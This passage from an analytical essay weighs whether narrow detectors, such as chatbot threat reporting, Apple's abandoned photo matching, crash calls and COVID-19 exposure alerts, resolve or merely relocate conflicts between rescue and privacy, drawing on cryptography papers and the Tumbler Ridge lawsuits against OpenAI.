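Before a company calls anyone about a worrying conversation, its chatbot can ask what the user means, refuse to help with a plan, try to calm him down, and offer the number of a local crisis line. None of this discloses anything to others, so a false alarm irritates the user only briefly, and the trigger can be very sensitive.

OpenAI already treats suicide differently from violence. When it described its reporting rule in August 2025, it said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. ChatGPT directs those users to helplines instead. That seems right in most cases, since armed officers are rarely the best people to send to someone who is suicidal, but it leaves the company with few ways to help a user who ignores the helpline and is about to act.

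Crisis lines probably do help the people who call them. *An Evaluation of Crisis Hotline Outcomes* (Madelyn Gould and colleagues, 2007) assessed suicidal callers at the beginning and end of their calls and found that their wish to die had weakened. The study had no comparison group, so some callers might have felt better without the call. It also can't show how many people call after a chatbot gives them a number, and the main weakness of any response that leaves the next step to the user is that they may not take it.

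One compromise is a trusted contact, a friend or relative whom the user names in advance and the company alerts in a serious emergency. In the same 2025 announcement, OpenAI said it was considering such a feature, which would work much like the guardians in SK Telecom's scam detector. A friend can judge better than a reviewer whether "I'm going to kill him" is a figure of speech. Someone planning a massacre is unlikely to name a contact, so trusted contacts can't replace the police in the most dangerous cases, but they could in many of the doubtful ones, where the user is probably miserable but may not be dangerous.

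None of these procedures works well for Nadia, the nurse whose husband has said he will kill her. Companies look for users who threaten other people, but she is the one under threat, and her husband may never have used Claude. If Anthropic reported him to the police because of her conversation, officers might arrive while she was still in the house with nowhere to go, and he would know she had talked. Alerting her trusted contact would help if she had named her sister, but would be disastrous if she had named her husband years ago, when they were happy. The safest course is usually to tell her how to reach a refuge, explain how to hide the conversation, and ask whether she wants anyone to call for help.

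## Whether narrow detection removes the conflict or moves it

A police report about Nadia's husband could put her in more danger, whereas an automatic call after a car crash rarely harms the driver. The table compares all eight cases on five questions that apply to any narrow detector. Phones have two rows because nudity warnings and crash calls go to different people.

| Case | Trigger | What the alarm discloses | To whom | What happens next | Who can change the trigger |
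|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug-sniffing dogs | A smell the dog has learned | That a bag or car probably holds drugs | The police | Officers open it and see everything inside | Trainers, slowly |
| Apple's photo matching (abandoned) | About 30 matches with listed images | Small copies of the matching photos | Apple's reviewers, then NCMEC | Apple closes the account and reports it | Apple and the groups that supply the list |
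| European message scanning | A match, or a classifier's score | An image or a conversation | The company, then often the police | A report, perhaps an investigation | The company, within limits set by EU law |
| Nudity warnings | A classifier's score | That a picture seems to show nudity | The child | The phone blurs the picture | Apple |
| Crash calls | Sensor readings, then 20 seconds without a response | A crash and its location | A dispatcher | A call back or an ambulance | Apple |
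| COVID-19 alerts | A risk score above a threshold | That the user was near an infected person | The user | She may isolate or take a test | The health authority |
| Clio, research version | A group above a minimum size | A description of the group and a count | Analysts | A study, or a closer look by safety staff | Anthropic |
| Differentially private counts | A noisy total above a cut-off | Roughly how many people are affected | Anyone who reads the figure | A general warning | Whoever publishes the figure |
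| Chatbot companies' police reports | A classifier's flag and a reviewer's judgement | A user's identity and an account of the threat | The police | A visit, an arrest or nothing | The company |

Most of these alarms disclose very little, so their designers have largely succeeded. The cases differ far more in who receives the alarm and what that person does with it. The recipient also determines how much it matters who controls what triggers the alarm. More children see a blurred picture if Apple makes its nudity filter more sensitive, but nobody else learns anything. If a chatbot company makes its threat classifier more sensitive, its staff read more private conversations and the police may visit more homes.

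### What separating information can achieve

*Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) presents the most optimistic view of such systems. A system has structured transparency to the extent that it enforces a chosen rule about who can learn what, when, and what they can do with it. Secret ballots and bomb-sniffing dogs are old examples. A dog can show that a bag is safe without revealing what is in it.

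Trask and colleagues argue that many conflicts over sensitive information come from bundling, which forces people to reveal several facts to share one. A bouncer needs to know only that a customer is old enough to come in, but her driving licence also shows her name and address. She can't cut out her date of birth and show him that, because he would have no reason to trust a scrap of card. A digital licence can carry a separate signature for each fact, so she can prove her age and reveal nothing else. In this example, the conflict between privacy and the age limit came only from the card.

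They divide the problem into five components:

- *Input privacy* lets someone process information without seeing it, as a postal worker carries a sealed letter. Phones provided it during the pandemic by checking for exposures themselves instead of sending their owners' contacts to a server.
- *Output privacy* prevents the recipient of a result from working backwards to other facts about the people behind it. Differential privacy does this for statistics.
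- *Input verification* lets the recipient check that information comes from a trustworthy source, as a signature does. A COVID-19 app needs it to reject invented infections.
- *Output verification* lets an outsider check that the operator processed the information as promised, ideally without seeing it. The Princeton proofs that outside groups had approved every entry on a list of images would do part of this job.
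- *Flow governance* gives everyone with a legitimate stake a guarantee about who can change how the system uses information. A safe-deposit box that opens only with several people's keys is a physical version.

These tools support a strong argument that narrow detection removes much of the conflict. Most people who object to a search object to what somebody else might learn or do as a result. Airport staff who open suitcases to look for bombs also see underwear and letters, which they don't need to see. If a detector can find the bomb without exposing the letters, the innocent passenger has much less to object to, and the case for searching no longer has to outweigh her embarrassment. The COVID-19 alerts are the best evidence that this can work on a large scale. They averted an estimated one million cases in England and Wales in a year without giving the authorities a record of who had met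 whom.

The argument depends on the danger being recognisable without its context. Trask and colleagues note that bundling also occurs when nobody can trust a piece of information without its context. Signatures solve this when the doubt is about where the information came from, as with the driving licence, but not when the context determines what the information means. A signature can prove that a man typed "I'm going to kill him", but only the rest of the conversation can show whether he was writing a novel. A crash or a copy of a listed image is much easier to recognise without context than a threat or an attempt at grooming.

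The tasks that Trask and colleagues want to make safer include searches for a single individual. But their main tool for output privacy is differential privacy, which by definition hides one person in danger about as well as it hides everyone else.

### A proof of the wrong thing

Trask and colleagues deliberately leave aside what a system ought to reveal, but concede that one must always ask "ideal for whom?" *Analyzing Cryptography in Context*, by Canetti, Ha and Kaptchuk, shows that much depends on the answer even when the mathematics is perfect.

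Cryptographers often prove a protocol secure by comparing it with an imaginary, completely trustworthy helper, called an ideal functionality. Everyone gives the helper their data, and it returns only the agreed result. The proof shows that the real protocol reveals no more than the helper would, but not that anyone should compute that result in the first place.

Suppose an employer has a list of its staff and an informer has a list of people who attended a union meeting. A secure protocol could give the employer the names that appear on both lists and reveal nothing about the other attendees. Even if the protocol's security proof were flawless, the employer could still use the result to sack every employee who attended.

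Canetti and colleagues therefore separate three tasks: proving what the protocol does, working out what properties the whole system will have in use, and deciding whether it is right to use it. For the second task, they surround the ideal functionality with two more layers. One contains ordinary software that is expected to behave in a certain way but is not proven to do so. The other contains human decisions that nobody can reduce to a program. The analyst must trace every piece of data in the system back to its source.

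In Apple's plan, somebody at a child-protection organisation chose the pictures used to make the hashes. That choice belongs in the human layer, so in this model only the curator's judgement keeps other kinds of image off the list. Apple had promised to learn nothing about images that didn't match the known CSAM database. Canetti and colleagues suggest it would be more exact to promise that Apple would learn nothing about images whose hashes differed from those *Apple had selected*. The two promises are equivalent only if Apple selects the right hashes.

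They then redesigned the protocol so that NCMEC would publish a sealed commitment to its list, Apple would have to prove it used exactly that list for everyone, and a judge would have to approve before Apple could decrypt a user's matching photos. This would prevent a rogue Apple employee from adding hashes. It wouldn't prevent NCMEC, or a government that controlled it, from listing something other than abuse, because no known program can verify that an image is CSAM. The model also leaves out Apple's power to change the software on people's phones.

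This analysis shows that proving how little a system discloses can't settle what people should use it for, and Apple's plan ended over that question. It doesn't show that narrow detection always moves the conflict, since all tools depend on human choices. Even with a police dog, an officer decides which car it will sniff.

### Who defines the danger

The European negotiations are the best evidence that narrow detection moves the conflict into the definition of the danger signal. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* lists open questions about what companies may look for, whose messages they may search and who must approve the search. A more accurate hash function wouldn't settle any of these. Legislators face the original choice between rescue and privacy again each time somebody proposes a wider definition.

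Crash detection is the best counterexample to the view that narrow detection moves the conflict to the definition of danger. Apple has adjusted the trigger, but the public argument was over false calls from ski slopes, not over what counts as a crash. A crash is a physical event, so identifying one doesn't require judging the owner's conduct. The ambulance also comes to help the owner, so she has little reason to fear a broader definition.

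### Which victims fall outside

Apple's plan to detect known child abuse images would not have helped a child whose abuser had just photographed her for the first time. A classifier might have found the new picture, but it would also have wrongly exposed more people's photos. In effect, the plan would have protected other people's privacy by leaving pictures like hers undetected.

The detector moves a burden onto her only if it replaces other help. Otherwise, she is no worse off than if Apple had built nothing. A government might spend less on social workers because it thinks technology has dealt with abuse, or a company might point to its list when parents ask for a better way to report an abuser. Apple never ran its plan, so nobody can say whether either would have happened. The risk is a good reason to judge a detector by how many of the people in danger it reaches, as well as by how few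 other people it exposes.

This worry applies least to COVID-19 alerts, because they also protected some people whose phones couldn't run the app. Catching a child abuser can also protect children the detector missed, but only those he would otherwise have abused.

### Who bears the errors

When a detector's mistakes harm people other than those it protects, it shifts a burden onto them, which is unfair even if no one loses privacy. The false crash calls from ski slopes are the clearest example, even though the worry about definitions applies little to crash detection.

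Nudity warnings on the same phones do not fit the claim, because the family that uses the feature also deals with its mistakes. The difference is who has to respond to the alarm, not how accurate the detector is.

Companies could remedy some of these harms with money. For example, Apple could pay for extra dispatchers in ski counties, so that a false call would disrupt emergency services much less. Money would help much less for a man whose neighbours watched armed police search his home because he swore at a chatbot.

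### What people owe once an alarm has gone off

A company that doesn't search its users' messages can appeal to Miller's view that nobody has a duty to go looking for people in danger. It can no longer do so once its detector has found someone in danger, because it is then much closer to Singer's passer-by, who has already seen the child in the pond and who nearly everyone agrees must do something. Building a detector therefore leaves the company with a duty to act that is much less disputed than the duty to look.

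The lawsuits over the Tumbler Ridge shooting, in which eight people died, will test how far American law accepts this. McIntyre (2026), in *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*, counts 41 suits by victims' families, survivors, the provincial government and the school district. They allege that OpenAI should have told the police after its system flagged the attacker's account, and that two employees who reviewed the account believed the user was a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. OpenAI has said it concluded that the threat didn't meet its threshold.

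Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, relies on the duty that *Tarasoff* placed on psychotherapists and argues that ChatGPT played a similar role for some users. OpenAI answered on 18 November that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist under California law, and that it had no duty to warn the police. It also argued that chatbot conversations deserve the same free-speech protection under the First Amendment as books and video games.

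The point about licences may well succeed in court, since *Tarasoff* was about a professional's duty. It is weaker as a moral defence, because Singer's passer-by would be at fault for ignoring the drowning child with or without a lifeguard's certificate. In a letter quoted by Michigan Public (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement" to the banned account. His apology doesn't establish a legal duty, but it suggests he thought the company had some moral reason to alert the police.

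Another of the eight claims that British Columbia filed in September, "negligent undertaking", depends even more directly on the detector. As Sharma (2026) describes it in *B.C. sues OpenAI*, the claim is that OpenAI publicly promised to detect and refer threats and then did so carelessly. Sharma considers it untested whether the authorities or the public relied on that promise. A company that had never looked for threats, or never said that it did, couldn't have broken such a promise.

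If courts accept this claim, they will give companies a reason not to know. American law on abuse images already does this by requiring companies to report what they find but not to search for it. A company that keeps its detector could protect itself by reporting everyone it flags, which would send the police to many more harmless people. Courts could weaken both incentives by asking whether the reviewers took reasonable care with the information they had, not just whether an attack followed.

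A duty to act can also override the limits that a detector's designers chose. Canetti and colleagues found an example in Apple's plan that, as far as they knew, nobody had noticed in years of public debate. Storage services often save space by encrypting identical files identically and keeping one shared copy. Suppose Paul has one listed image, and Victor has enough listed images to pass the threshold, including the same one as Paul. When Apple decrypts Victor's matching photos, it can see that Paul has stored that file too. On the researchers' reading of American law, Apple would then probably have to report Paul as well, although the threshold was supposed to keep his one match secret.

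The model assumes end-to-end encryption, which iCloud photos didn't have in 2021, so the leak would have mattered mainly if Apple had later added such encryption. Apple had presented the threshold as a limit on what it could learn, and the duty to report applies to whatever a company knows, however it found out.

A design that reduces a conversation to a single flag can't guarantee that the conversation will stay private once the flag becomes evidence. OpenAI's lawyers tried to block the release of thousands of messages between the Tumbler Ridge attacker and ChatGPT, but the company lost a bid to keep the logs secret, according to Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret*. There are good reasons to open these logs. A statement by the Government of British Columbia (2026) accuses OpenAI of failing to report "explicit, flagged threats", and outsiders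 can't judge whether the threats were explicit without reading them.

COVID-19 alerts avoided nearly all of this. The server held no information about who had been warned, so the health service couldn't have a duty to visit those people or be blamed for not visiting them.

### When a smaller conflict is progress

A defender of narrow detectors can accept much of this and reply that moving a conflict is often worthwhile. Arguing about who should maintain a list of abuse images is better than having strangers read everyone's messages. No policy removes every hard choice, so it would be odd to reject a design for leaving a smaller one.

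The reply works only if the remaining conflict is smaller, but a detector that exposes less about each person may be used on far more people. Suppose the police read the messages of 1,000 suspects a year, and a detector then scans 100 million people and wrongly flags one in 1,000. If reviewers read what it flags, they will read the messages of about 100,000 harmless people, at least 100 times as many as the police did. To keep that number to 1,000, the detector could wrongly flag no more than one person in 100,000. Apple's target of one account in a trillion would easily meet that standard, but a classifier that looks for threats probably wouldn't.

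This comparison somewhat understates the detector's benefits, because the detector may also find dangerous people whom the police never suspected. Saving more lives could justify reading more messages. But then the defender has to argue that the extra lives saved justify the extra intrusion, and can no longer say that the design avoids a choice between safety and privacy. Anyone who holds a control account of privacy will also count the 100 million scans as losses of privacy, even if no human reads the results.

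The people affected by the remaining decision must also be able to see it and challenge it. Drug dogs fail this test, because an officer may never have to explain why he chose a particular car. Decentralised COVID-19 apps did much better. Officials still had to choose how much risk should trigger an alert, but doctors and journalists could debate that threshold openly, and a bad choice didn't give the government anyone's contacts.

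Apple's photo-scanning plan is the hardest case to judge. It would have exposed very few innocent photos, but a government could have demanded additions to the list of images it searched for, which users couldn't inspect. The plan would remove the conflict in a country whose courts would block such a demand, but not in one where the police write the list.

### What makes some cases easier

An alarm is easier to defend when it can be checked without exposing much more. An ambulance crew can see whether a car has crashed. Police can check a dog's alert only by opening the suitcase, which is the intrusion the dog was meant to prevent. A written threat is harder still to check, because searching a man's flat and finding no bomb doesn't show whether he meant what he wrote.

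Sending the alarm to the person at risk also helps, because that person has the most reason to act on it and the least reason to misuse it. This is why exposure alerts and nudity warnings raise fewer objections than systems that report to a company or the police.

The most important feature is probably a response that is easy to reverse. Nudity warnings cause little trouble when they are wrong, because a teenager can tap through them. Apple's photo matching had a much more reliable trigger, but it drew far more opposition because it could lead to a police investigation. Changing the response can turn an easy case into a hard one even if the detector stays the same, as Britain's plan to block nude pictures instead of blurring them would.

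These features don't always suit the people who most need help. An unconscious driver and a child frightened into silence by a blackmailer both need someone else to know. An ambulance crew can turn back if the driver isn't hurt, but an alarm about the child can't be undone once it reaches the wrong adult. The same is true for Nadia. Even if a detector revealed only that she was in danger, someone would still have to decide whether telling the police would save her or get her killed.
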